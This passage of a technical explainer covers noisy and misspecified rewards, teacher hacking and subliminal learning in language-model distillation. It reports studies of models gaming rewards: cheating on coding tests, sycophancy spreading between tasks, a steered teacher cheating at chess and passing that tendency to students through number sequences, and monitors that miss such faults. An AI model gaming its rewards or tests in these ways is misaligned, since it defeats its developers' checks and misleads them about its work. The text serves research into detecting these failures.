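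A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. Replacing each recorded reward r with (r − ρ⁺)/J restores the average reward to 1 for correct replies and 0 for wrong ones. With 10% errors of each kind, an accepted reply gets 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) develops corrections of this kind, including an adjustment for the effect of noise on the standard deviation. These corrections improved results by up to 6.7 percentage points in maths and 1.5 in coding.

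Dividing by J matters most when training includes a KL penalty of fixed strength, because halving the reward signal then has the same effect as doubling the penalty. However, it also magnifies the remaining noise and requires measuring the error rates on examples with known answers. Gupta and Joshi note that the correction must come after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

### Resampling and trajectory weighting

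Even with exact advantages, computing weights in small batches adds noise. AWAC, which estimates advantages with a learned Q-function, divides each weight by the total weight in its batch. A batch of poor actions then has as much influence as a batch of good ones. With one action per batch, every weight is 1 and the method becomes plain imitation.

In *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether the bias from small batches explained why AWAC failed on combined datasets. AWAC could teach a simulated humanoid to stand from recordings of an agent learning to stand, walk or run, but not when they combined the three sets. Their alternative, ASAC, samples recorded actions with probability proportional to exp(A/β) and weights them equally. This removes the small-batch bias, except for a little that returns because some stored advantages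 are out of date.

| Method and data | Average score over four simulated bodies |
|---|---|
| AWAC, recordings from the target task | 88.9 |
| AWAC, recordings from several tasks | 69.1 |
| The same, with larger networks | 89.0 |
| The same, with larger networks and five value networks | 91.8 |
| ASAC, with larger networks and five value networks | 89.0 |

Resampling did no better than weighting, while larger networks recovered all the performance lost when the extra data was added. Cetin and colleagues concluded that the variance of the weights was not the limiting factor. Resampling also cannot correct a noisy advantage, since an action whose advantage is overestimated by chance then appears many times instead of having one large weight.

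A year earlier, Hong and colleagues had weighted whole trajectories. They sampled each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(return/α), with returns scaled from 0 to 1 and α set to 0.1 or 0.2, and trained existing algorithms on the samples. A second version subtracted a baseline, the expected return from the trajectory's first state.

They also derived a bound on how far the true average return of the reweighted behaviour can be from the weighted average in the data. The bound loosens as the sum of the squared weights grows. For weights that add up to one, this sum is the reciprocal of the effective sample size. The bound does not hold when the weights depend on luck, as in the coin-flip example.

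Advantage-weighted sampling greatly improved imitation on some tasks when good trajectories were rare. With 5% expert recordings and 95% random behaviour, plain imitation scored 0.01 on a simulated walker, where 1 is the expert's level, and advantage-weighted sampling scored 1.03. On a hopping robot, the score rose from 0.04 to 0.97, but on a simulated cheetah it rose only from 0.02 to 0.14.

Both versions still beat uniform sampling in three simple control tasks where the environment replaced 10% of actions with random ones. This is a mild test of the bias towards luck, because the replacements occur at the same rate in all trajectories, and noise of equal size cancels out of the average weights.

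Larger networks may make the reweighting unnecessary. Cetin and colleagues trained IQL, a related algorithm, on six datasets in which 10% of the trajectories were good. With larger networks and uniform sampling, its total score was 500, compared with 478 for smaller networks with trajectory weighting. AWAC reached only 431 at best, so larger networks did not help every algorithm equally.

### Measurements from language-model training

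Most of the recent experiments add random errors to the rewards in GRPO, which uses signed weights on fresh samples. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short Python problems with three unit tests each, and flipped test results with probability p. They varied which results were flipped together. The table gives the best validation scores at p = 10%, measured with the correct tests.

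| What the error inverts | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a whole group of replies | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one reply | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one reply | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The first two kinds of error lower the score by at most 1.4 points, and the last two lower it by 3 to 4.6, although the error rate is the same. Inverting a whole group exactly reverses every advantage in it and leaves the other groups correct. If a fraction p of groups is inverted, the average advantage is therefore 1 − 2p times the true one, or 80% at p = 10%. Errors in individual replies disturb the comparisons within many groups at once. Most of these figures come from only one or two training runs.

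Plesner and colleagues increased whole-group errors further for the Qwen model. The average score over two late checkpoints stayed within one point of the clean result up to p = 20% and within about two points at 30%, then dropped sharply at 40% and above. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't establish a safe level of noise.

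The error rate alone does not determine the learning signal. If each group has a 10% chance of having all its wrong results accepted and an independent 10% chance of having all its correct results rejected, then 81% of groups stay intact, 1% are reversed, and 18% give no signal because all their rewards are equal. The average advantage is again 80% of the true one, but the variance of the advantage is half what it is under simple inversion.

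Accepting wrong replies usually does more damage than rejecting correct ones. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks after clean GRPO training. Rejecting 10% of correct replies lowered this to 47.8%, and accepting 10% of wrong ones lowered it to 46.8%. J is 0.9 in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that most replies to hard problems are wrong. If one reply in a group of eight is correct, a 10% error rate produces an average of 0.7 false acceptances and 0.1 false rejections per group.

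Tolerance of noise also varies greatly between models. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% when trained with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% inversion. Another study, which used a KL penalty and no clipping, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the more reassuring results may not apply widely.

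Plesner and colleagues got less predictable results when they replaced the unit tests with a judge. The Qwen model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. These are single runs, and each judge graded the output of a different student, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the judges' accuracy.

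Noise that stays the same throughout training is more harmful. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined claims that models can learn from entirely wrong answer keys, and found that some of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Models trained on truly wrong answers did 8–10% worse on maths than models trained on clean data. Human annotation errors in a database-query task lowered performance by 5–12%. Improved versions of GRPO did no better than the basic algorithm.

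Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors could partly cancel over training. But in imitation from a fixed record, a developer who scores the teacher's replies once and stores the weights repeats the same errors in every pass over the data. Longer training does not average these errors out, but scoring the replies again or recording more replies can.

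## When the reward or the teacher's scoring is wrong

Scoring a reply again can correct a random error, but not one that the judge makes every time. If a judge always overrates confident replies, a second score repeats the mistake, and training on more scored replies only teaches the student the error more precisely. A reward with such a systematic error is misspecified, meaning that it scores some behaviour higher or lower than its designers would want.

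### Reply D with a score of 1.2

Suppose the judge in the running example gives the worthless reply D a score of 1.2 every time, perhaps because D is long and sounds confident, and scores the other three replies correctly. D now looks like the best reply. The teacher's average score also rises from 0.5 to 0.62, so A's apparent advantage falls from 0.1 to −0.02 even though the judge scored A correctly.

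| Weights | D's probability | Average score | True average reward | True average with correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Exponential, β = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Exponential, β = 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Exponential, β = 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.15 | 0.22 | 0.99 |

At β = 0.5 the student still does slightly better than a plain copy of the teacher, because it gives C more often and B less often. At β = 0.1 it does far worse. The average score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady progress. Recording a million replies instead of a thousand would give the same figures.

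As 1/β increases, the true average changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the score and the true reward over the student's current replies. Their correlation over the teacher's replies is 0.42, so lowering the temperature β helps at first. But this also makes D more common, and D is the reply on which the score and the true reward disagree. The true average peaks at a β of about 0.57, where the covariance reaches zero, and below about 0.27 the student does worse than plain imitation.

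*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a turning point the hacking threshold and proves that, under certain conditions, a family of exponentially weighted policies has at most one. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that, in a simplified model of choosing among sampled replies, the best temperature rises as the reward becomes less accurate.

The problem can occur even when score and quality are highly correlated on ordinary replies. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives each of two replies 49% of the time and a third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Weighted by how often the model gives each reply, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.88. Yet as β approaches zero, the student gives only the third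 reply, which has the highest score but the lowest quality.

The size of an error matters less than which replies it favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that errors among the highest-scoring replies do the most damage, because the exponential magnifies them. In the running example, with β = 0.1, swapping the scores of the two worst replies leaves the average reward at about 0.99, while swapping those of the two best lowers it to 0.60.

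Some other weights are less affected by D's score. Filtering keeps the replies that score above the new average of 0.62, which are C and D. The student's true average is then 0.67, because the teacher gives C twice as often as D. If the teacher's rates for A and D were swapped, it would be only 0.33. Capping exponential weights at 20 raises the true average from 0.22 to 0.66 at β = 0.1, because C and D both reach the cap. With correct scores, the cap would have lowered it from 0.99 to 0.91. But signed weights on fresh samples maximise the average score, so training ends with the student always giving D.

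### Errors with no upper limit

D's score is wrong by a fixed amount, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors that can be arbitrarily large. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a reply and X is the error, and ask whether penalising the student's KL divergence from the original policy protects it from these errors.

The effect of scoring errors depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy. These policies may be no better than the original in true value.

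For example, suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t³. Replies with errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion. A student that produces such replies 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead produces replies with errors above a million once in 100,000 replies, the gain is at least as large and the KL divergence is 0.0003. If the probability of exceeding t shrank like exp(−t), the KL divergence would be about 10 in either case.

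The result applies directly to exponential weights, because they produce the policy with the highest average score for a given KL. The formula for that policy divides by Z, the average weight. With heavy-tailed errors, Z is infinite at every temperature, so the target policy does not exist. Training still runs because a real record is finite, but the largest error dominates the weights. With the 1/t³ tail, the largest error is typically about 10 among 1,000 replies and about 100 among a million. At β = 1, these errors multiply a weight by about 22,000 and 10⁴³ respectively, so a larger record makes the outcome worse.

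Kwa and colleagues show a related weakness in filtering. If the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the selected replies back to that of the original policy. The student then imitates replies that were selected mainly because their scores were too high.

Light-tailed errors can be harmless. If they are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the true value achieved grows without limit as β approaches zero. But independence is a strong assumption, and weaker versions may not be enough. An error that averages zero at every level of quality can still do harm if it varies more for mediocre replies than for excellent ones, because the highest scores then go to mediocre replies. In the running example, the error is bounded but falls on the worst reply.

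For current reward models, this dependence looks like the more pressing concern. Kwa and colleagues examined two such models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have needed a KL divergence of about 13 to raise its average score by about 0.02. The search could not cover all possible texts, so it does not rule out rare extreme errors.

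Bounded rewards remove the heavy tail, and a checker that returns 0 or 1 is already bounded. But clipping other rewards can introduce a new error. For example, clipping a trading program's profits removes the incentive to avoid enormous losses.

### Teachers that learned the wrong thing

A student trained without any reward can still pick up the effects of a wrong reward if its teacher learned from one. A teacher trained to its optimum on the scores above, with β = 0.5, gives D 25% of the time, and a student that imitates it does the same.

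Methods that use the policy shift subtract what the teacher already did before reinforcement learning, but they keep everything the teacher learned from it, including mistakes. Some also amplify the shift, which takes the student further than the teacher went. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the shift by a factor λ, which has the same role as 1/β. With λ above 1, its students outperformed those trained with ordinary on-policy distillation in maths and coding, and a student that learned from several specialists outperformed all of them.

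In the running example, λ = 2 has the same effect as halving β. A student that starts from the original policy then gives D 43% of the time, and its true average is 0.49, compared with the teacher's 0.54. With λ = 5 the true average is 0.22. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026), which extrapolates a teacher's internal activations instead of its probabilities, warns that going beyond the teacher could amplify errors from reinforcement learning as well as copy them. The gains Yang and colleagues report come from tasks where programs can check answers and a wrong reward is therefore less likely.

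A student that trains only on its own text can still learn harmful behaviour from its teacher. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), on-policy distillation passed harmful behaviour from teachers to students, although the students saw only the teachers' probabilities for tokens the students had chosen. The transfer was strongest on prompts from the task where the teacher had learned the behaviour.

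The student may also engage in reward hacking, raising a score without doing what its designers wanted, in ways that the teacher never demonstrated. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes models that trained on demonstrations of minor hacks and later found new ones in new environments. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), learning only to cheat on coding tests raised a model's sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training for sycophancy raised cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. These results come from optimising a reward rather than imitating a teacher, so they show how much hacking can spread between tasks but don't measure how much of it distillation would transfer.

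### Teachers that misjudge the student's text

In on-policy distillation, a teacher that writes well can still score the student's unfamiliar text inaccurately. Cui and colleagues studied this by comparing successful runs with one that collapsed.

The successful runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter student and two teachers, JustRL and DeepScaleR. Other researchers had produced both teachers by applying reinforcement learning to the student's starting model. In the run that collapsed, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without instruction training. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and in each round the student wrote eight replies to each of 32 maths problems. The table compares JustRL with Qwen3-4B on 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. Truncated replies reached the length limit, which was 16,384 tokens for the JustRL pair and 8,192 for the Qwen3 pair.

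| Model | Correct | Average length in tokens | Truncated | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

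The loss converged smoothly in both runs, so the training curves did not reveal the collapse. To see what the students had learned, Cui and colleagues took the 10% of the initial student's replies that the teacher scored highest and the 10% it scored lowest. They then measured how much training had widened the gap between the two groups in the student's log-probabilities. The gap grew to 0.07 with JustRL and to about 26 with Qwen3-4B, so the student that collapsed had learned its teacher's preferences far more strongly than the other.

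These preferences were visible before training. Cui and colleagues ranked the initial student's replies by their average teacher advantage and divided them into ten equal groups. With JustRL as the teacher, groups with a higher advantage had more correct answers and shorter replies. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy stayed near zero even in the top group, while length, truncation and repetition all increased with advantage. One top-ranked reply to a problem about a morning walk consisted almost entirely of the fragment "T 10", repeated 2,043 times. Ranking a sample of replies this way requires no training, so a developer can do it before choosing a teacher.

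The formula for the advantage helps to explain why loops score well. At any position, the advantage averaged over the student's possible choices equals minus the reverse KL, so this average is never positive. It is close to zero, its maximum, where both models give nearly all their probability to the same next token, as they do in a loop. The models' predictions differ more on sensible reasoning, which lowers its average.

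Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Mismatch Matters*. Repeating a fragment sixteen times reduced the KL between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When they gave the teacher the beginning of one of the student's loops, it continued the loop in 93% of cases. The Qwen3-4B teacher's own replies had no severe repetition, but a model that doesn't start loops can still easily predict the rest of an existing one. During training, the share of the student's replies that contained loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%.

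Agreement between the models is therefore a poor guide to where the teacher's scores are useful. Training on the 60% of positions where the models agreed most raised the student's accuracy from 6.9% to only 7.2%, while training on the 20% where they disagreed most raised it to 14.6%. *Mismatch Matters* proposes limiting the penalty for tokens that are almost impossible under the teacher, and directly raising the probability of tokens that are likely under the teacher but that the student rarely samples. This increased accuracy to about 20%.

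The teacher's judgement can also get worse without any repetition. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) let a teacher take over the student's replies at different points and finish them. The teacher reached the correct answer less often when it inherited a longer part of a wrong reply. The proposed method therefore trains on the whole reply when the student succeeds, but only on the opening part when it fails. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead trains the teacher, using reinforcement learning, to continue the student's partial replies. It rewards correct final answers, so the teacher can learn to abandon a bad line of reasoning. The student will learn from the teacher's probability for each token, which this reward does not directly check.

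### Did the successful student learn anything new?

If distillation mainly amplifies what a student already does, its successes and its collapse have the same cause. Cui and colleagues tested for this amplification by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k replies is correct. The trained students were far ahead with a single reply, but their lead shrank as k grew and was gone by 256 replies per problem.

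The trained students still solved a few problems that the initial student had not solved in 256 attempts. Cui and colleagues drew another 768 replies from the initial student for each of these problems and checked solutions by hand. Some of the trained students' correct answers rested on invalid reasoning, and the automatic checker had missed some valid solutions by the initial student. After these corrections, the initial student had solved every problem that the trained students had. It had solved 73 of the 90 problems, compared with 65 for the student that learned from JustRL and 63 for the one that learned from DeepScaleR.

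Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the audit gave extra attempts only to the initial student. The difference between 73 and 65 therefore overstates any loss. The evidence that familiar problems became easier is stronger. With JustRL, the success rate rose on 90.6% of the problems that the initial student could solve, and the average gain across all of these problems was 22.6 percentage points. With DeepScaleR, it rose on 84.4%, and the average gain was 14.7 points.

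The initial student also wrote loops occasionally. Cui and colleagues therefore tried two ways of changing which replies the teacher could reinforce.

The first masks every reply that reaches the length limit, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The student recovered from the early stages of collapse, even though only about 10% of its replies still contributed to the gradient. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, average accuracy on four competition sets rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. Training without masking also failed with larger teachers of 8 and 30 billion parameters, where masking added 0.5 and 2.6 points, respectively. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, accuracy fell on two of the four sets.

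The second remedy starts from a student that rarely writes loops after supervised fine-tuning. This student never collapsed and reached 16.4%. Part of that lead may come from its better starting point.

### Students that match the teacher but miss the goal

Even a sensible teacher only approximates what its developers want, so a student can move closer to the teacher and further from the goal. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call this teacher hacking. Measuring it requires knowing the goal exactly, so they built an experiment in which a third model defines the goal.

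This third model, the oracle, was a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5. A smaller teacher and an even smaller student first learned from a limited set of the oracle's replies (25,000 for news summaries). The student then learned from the teacher's token probabilities on 200,000 prompts. Tiapkin and colleagues tracked the student's KL distance from the teacher, which training was meant to reduce, and its distance from the oracle, which represented the real goal. They measured both on held-out prompts, which distinguishes teacher hacking from ordinary overfitting, where the student stops getting closer even to the teacher on new prompts.

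With a fixed set of teacher replies and up to 50 passes over the data, the distance from the teacher kept falling. The distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Three changes prevented or reduced the effect:

- Fresh replies for every batch prevented it, whether the teacher or the student wrote them.
- Stopping after one to three passes kept the distance from the oracle stable.
- More varied data reduced it. For a fixed number of replies, one reply to each of many prompts worked better than several replies to fewer prompts. If the prompts were fixed, two or three replies to each worked better than one.

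Fresh student samples fixed the problem here, but in the experiments on repetition they contained the loops that the teacher rewarded. The results probably differ because Tiapkin and colleagues started with a student already fine-tuned on good replies, much like the student that avoided collapse in Cui and colleagues' experiments.

Fresh samples do not always prevent the effect. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 students on maths with 25 combinations of teacher and student sizes. In every run, accuracy on held-out problems at first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting student. It then levelled off in some runs and fell in others. Wherever accuracy fell, the reward derived from the teacher kept rising, as the score does in the four-reply table. The decline was clearest with the smallest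 teachers.

When the teacher's preferences differ from the goal, the student can also get worse at something it already does well. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) examined tasks in which an agent takes many actions. In successful runs, the student sometimes took actions to which the teacher assigned low probability. Forward KL makes the student less likely to take any such action, whether or not it worked. Within five updates, the student's average probability of taking successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured fell from 0.36 to 0.12. Of 25 decisive choices in tasks the student later failed, 22 lost at least half their probability over the same updates.

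### What each safeguard misses

A KL anchor limits how far the student can move, but does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. In the running example at β = 0.5, the student's KL from the teacher is 0.20 with correct scores and 0.22 with D overrated, so the distance is almost no help in detecting the error. The Qwen3-4B run collapsed despite an anchor to the initial student. The anchor's coefficient was only 0.001, so the run is little evidence about stronger anchors. But the collapsed student's replies were still probable under the initial student, and an anchor does little to discourage such replies.

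Early stopping requires a measure that does not share the reward's error, because the reward keeps improving. A fixed KL limit is not a substitute, since accuracy peaked at a KL of about 0.08 to 0.10, depending on the teacher, for the 7-billion-parameter student of Bao and colleagues, but other students showed no consistent pattern. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest a warning sign that can be used without knowing the goal. The student's distance from the teacher normally falls in a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and teacher hacking coincided with a departure from that line.

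Average performance can also hide a harmful change. The collapsed student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4% while nearly all its replies became endless, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have let training continue. In the running example, even at the best temperature, the student gives D 23% of the time, more than twice as often as the teacher.

Masking works only for faults that someone has learned to detect. Cui and colleagues masked replies that reached the length limit, but one reply with a high advantage repeated a fragment more than 2,000 times and stopped after 6,465 tokens, below the limit, so it was not masked. *Steering RL training* compared monitors that remove suspected reward hacks from reinforcement learning. A perfectly accurate monitor prevented hacking without lowering coding performance, while less accurate monitors still reduced hacking but tended to lower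 coding performance. *Imprinting* (2026) found that harmful tendencies from a teacher could survive removing suspicious tokens, rewriting replies and a later round of preference training.

Using several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a second judge correctly gives D a score of 0. With β = 0.1, averaging the two judges' scores raises the student's true average from 0.22 to 0.98. If the second judge also overrates confident replies and gives D a score of 1.0, the student's true average rises only to 0.43.

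*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses another problem, which arises when one model filters replies and another ranks those that pass. The filter wrongly accepts some unsafe replies, and the ranking can then favour them. Detectors trained on one kind of fault can also miss others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, detectors trained on sycophancy recognised padded replies fairly well, and vice versa, with scores of 0.75 to 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of these faults and cheating on code.

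Reading the most heavily weighted replies takes little effort and targets the scoring errors that exponential weights amplify most. A developer should draw the replies in proportion to their weights. In the running example at β = 0.5, a sample of ten replies drawn this way misses D 5% of the time, compared with 35% for ten drawn uniformly from the record. Good replies that the judge underrated have low weights, so the developer should also read some from the bottom of the list. The check also fails if the reader overrates D as the judge did.

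Some harmful training examples look fine even to a careful reader. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers prompted a model to exploit faulty tests in coding problems, discarded the answers that did so, and trained the model on the rest without the prompt. Reward hacking still increased. The remaining answers were correct, so checking only the final answers would have found nothing wrong, but half of the accompanying reasoning mentioned the tests and about a third stated an intention to pass them.

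## Testing which preferences the student has taken on

Reading the training examples may not reveal what a student will learn from them, so a developer also has to test the student. In the running example, exponential weights at β = 0.5 raise the student's rate of reply C from 20% to 44%. The student may have learned to favour whatever makes C good, or only memorised C.

### Three claims about a student

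A developer might claim that the student produces the preferred replies on familiar prompts, that it ranks unseen pairs of replies as the teacher does, or that it keeps the preference in new situations. If the student has just memorised its training replies, only the first claim can be true.

To test the ranking, a developer takes two replies, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt left out of training and computes

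[log π_student(y₁) − log π_student(y₂)] − [log π_start(y₁) − log π_start(y₂)]

where π_start is the student before training. A positive result means that training moved the student towards y₁. The developer then counts how often the sign agrees with the teacher's preference, measured by rewards or by the teacher's own policy shift. Guessing would give 50%, and with 400 pairs the standard error is 2.5 percentage points.

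The starting probabilities matter because a student can take on a preference and still produce the worse reply more often. At β = 1, a student that began as a copy of the teacher produces A 42% of the time and C 31%, but the formula gives 0.4 in favour of C, exactly the difference between the two advantages divided by β.

Preferences can also depend on surrounding text that seems irrelevant. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students that picked up a teacher's preference for wolves. One student's training examples all began with a system prompt (a standing instruction) that introduced the model as ChatGPT. This student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt introduced it as Qwen. A test of new situations should therefore vary the instructions as well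 as the task.

### Three students from the same trajectories

Suppose a teacher has come to prefer admitting uncertainty over guessing. The test has five steps:

1. Write down the preference, how to measure it and which result would count as success.
2. Record several of the teacher's replies to each prompt, and set some prompts aside.
3. Train three students from the same starting model on the same replies. One gets the true weights, one gets equal weights, and one gets the true weights shuffled among the replies to each prompt.
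4. Compare the students on held-out pairs and on new tasks.
5. Repeat everything with new random seeds, including the recording of the teacher's replies.

A developer who chooses the preference in advance is less likely to find one by chance. If a developer checks 20 unrelated preferences at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The result can also depend on which checkpoint the developer tests. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), one student had partly learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. It did so on 8.5% of such prompts at the end of training, but on 17.0% two checkpoints earlier.

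It also helps to measure the preference in more than one way. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned their teacher's favourite animal in everyday answers.

The equal-weight student shows the effect of training on the teacher's replies without advantage weighting. The shuffled weights test whether uneven weights change the student regardless of which replies receive them. At β = 0.1, the weights are so uneven that the four-reply record of 1,000 examples is equivalent to only about 215 equally weighted ones. Shuffling preserves this unevenness but breaks the link between a reply's weight and its advantage. On average, the shuffled student still copies the teacher, but with the larger random errors that come from a smaller record.

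The table shows how to interpret changes in agreement with the teacher on held-out pairs, relative to the starting student.

| True weights | Equal weights | Shuffled weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | No change | No change | The weights passed on the preference |
| Rises | Rises less | Rises less | Both the replies and the weights contributed |
| Rises | Rises equally | Rises equally | The replies were enough, and the weights added nothing |
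| Rises | No change | Rises equally | Concentrating on fewer examples caused the rise |
| No change | Rises | Rises | The weights cancelled a preference present in the replies |
| No change | No change | No change | Nothing passed, or the measure was too weak |

If the equal-weight student improves, a further control can show whether fine-tuning on any similar text would have done the same. The control is another student that learns with equal weights from a neutral teacher, such as the teacher before reinforcement learning.

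Repeating only the training underestimates the variation between runs. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the data mattered much more than the training seed. In Dubiński and colleagues' main French experiment, each of three runs had its own teacher, dataset and student, and the final rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

### Preferences that pass without weights

The equal-weight control is essential because a student can acquire a preference from text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers, then used plain imitation to train a student on the rest, without giving it the instruction. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often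 than before, according to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*.

Gisler, He and Qiu tested whether preferences transfer through ordinary language. They had a GPT-4.1 nano teacher with a favourite animal paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and another model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The student, a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, learned from these paraphrases, while a control learned from those of a teacher with no favourite animal. Compared with the control, a dolphin-loving teacher raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points, and an eagle-loving teacher raised the preference for eagles by 11.1. The effects for elephants and wolves were below 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

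The dolphin effect was almost as large, at 18.1 points, when the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins. The control's paraphrases of the same insults did not significantly change the student's preference, so frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain the result.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that more complex behaviour can pass in the same way. They modified a teacher's internal activations so that it cheated at a computer chess game it could not win fairly. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for the controls. In the French experiment, the students answered 23.5% of prompts with female names in French, and none of the prompts with male names. The rate was 20.2% for names the teacher had not seen in training and 17.3% for a new prompt format, which is evidence that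 the students learned a rule and not just a set of names.

In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens. When a student learned the French rule only from the tokens the teacher had written, it needed 50 times as many examples and the effect was weaker. Methods that compare full token probabilities, as DeepSeek's does, may therefore pass on more unintended behaviour, although these experiments did not test on-policy distillation.

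### Why a shared starting model matters

In most of these experiments, the teacher and student start from the same model. Dubiński and colleagues report that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in the original work. When they tried to pass on skill at counting letters, a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised a Qwen student's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, but a student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

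*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts a model's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. This shift slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour owls. In another model, the direction that represents owls has different effects on numbers, so training that model on the numbers does not give it the same preference.

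Two interventions support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers, almost no preference passed to the student. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half the effect. The account may be incomplete, because Dubiński and colleagues found that students that had learned skills this way handled unfamiliar inputs better than models steered with a single vector.

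### Weights that carry a hidden preference

The choice of examples can pass on a preference even if the teacher wrote none of them. Feng, Springer and colleagues studied a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing collection of preferred and rejected replies. A scoring model evaluates each pair with and without an instruction to love owls. The pair's score is

[log π(y⁺|owls) − log π(y⁻|owls)] − [log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)]

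where y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ is the rejected one, and "owls" means that the instruction is present. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains the student on them with DPO.

This score has the same form as the difference between two policy shifts, with an instruction in place of reinforcement learning. Students trained on the selected pairs became fonder of owls. A teacher's weights can therefore transfer preferences the developer did not intend, and a developer who tests only the intended preference will miss them. The three-student comparison can reveal them if the developer also lists a few unintended preferences in advance. If a preference rises only in the student trained with the true weights, it must have come through the weights.

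### What filtering by outcome leaves in

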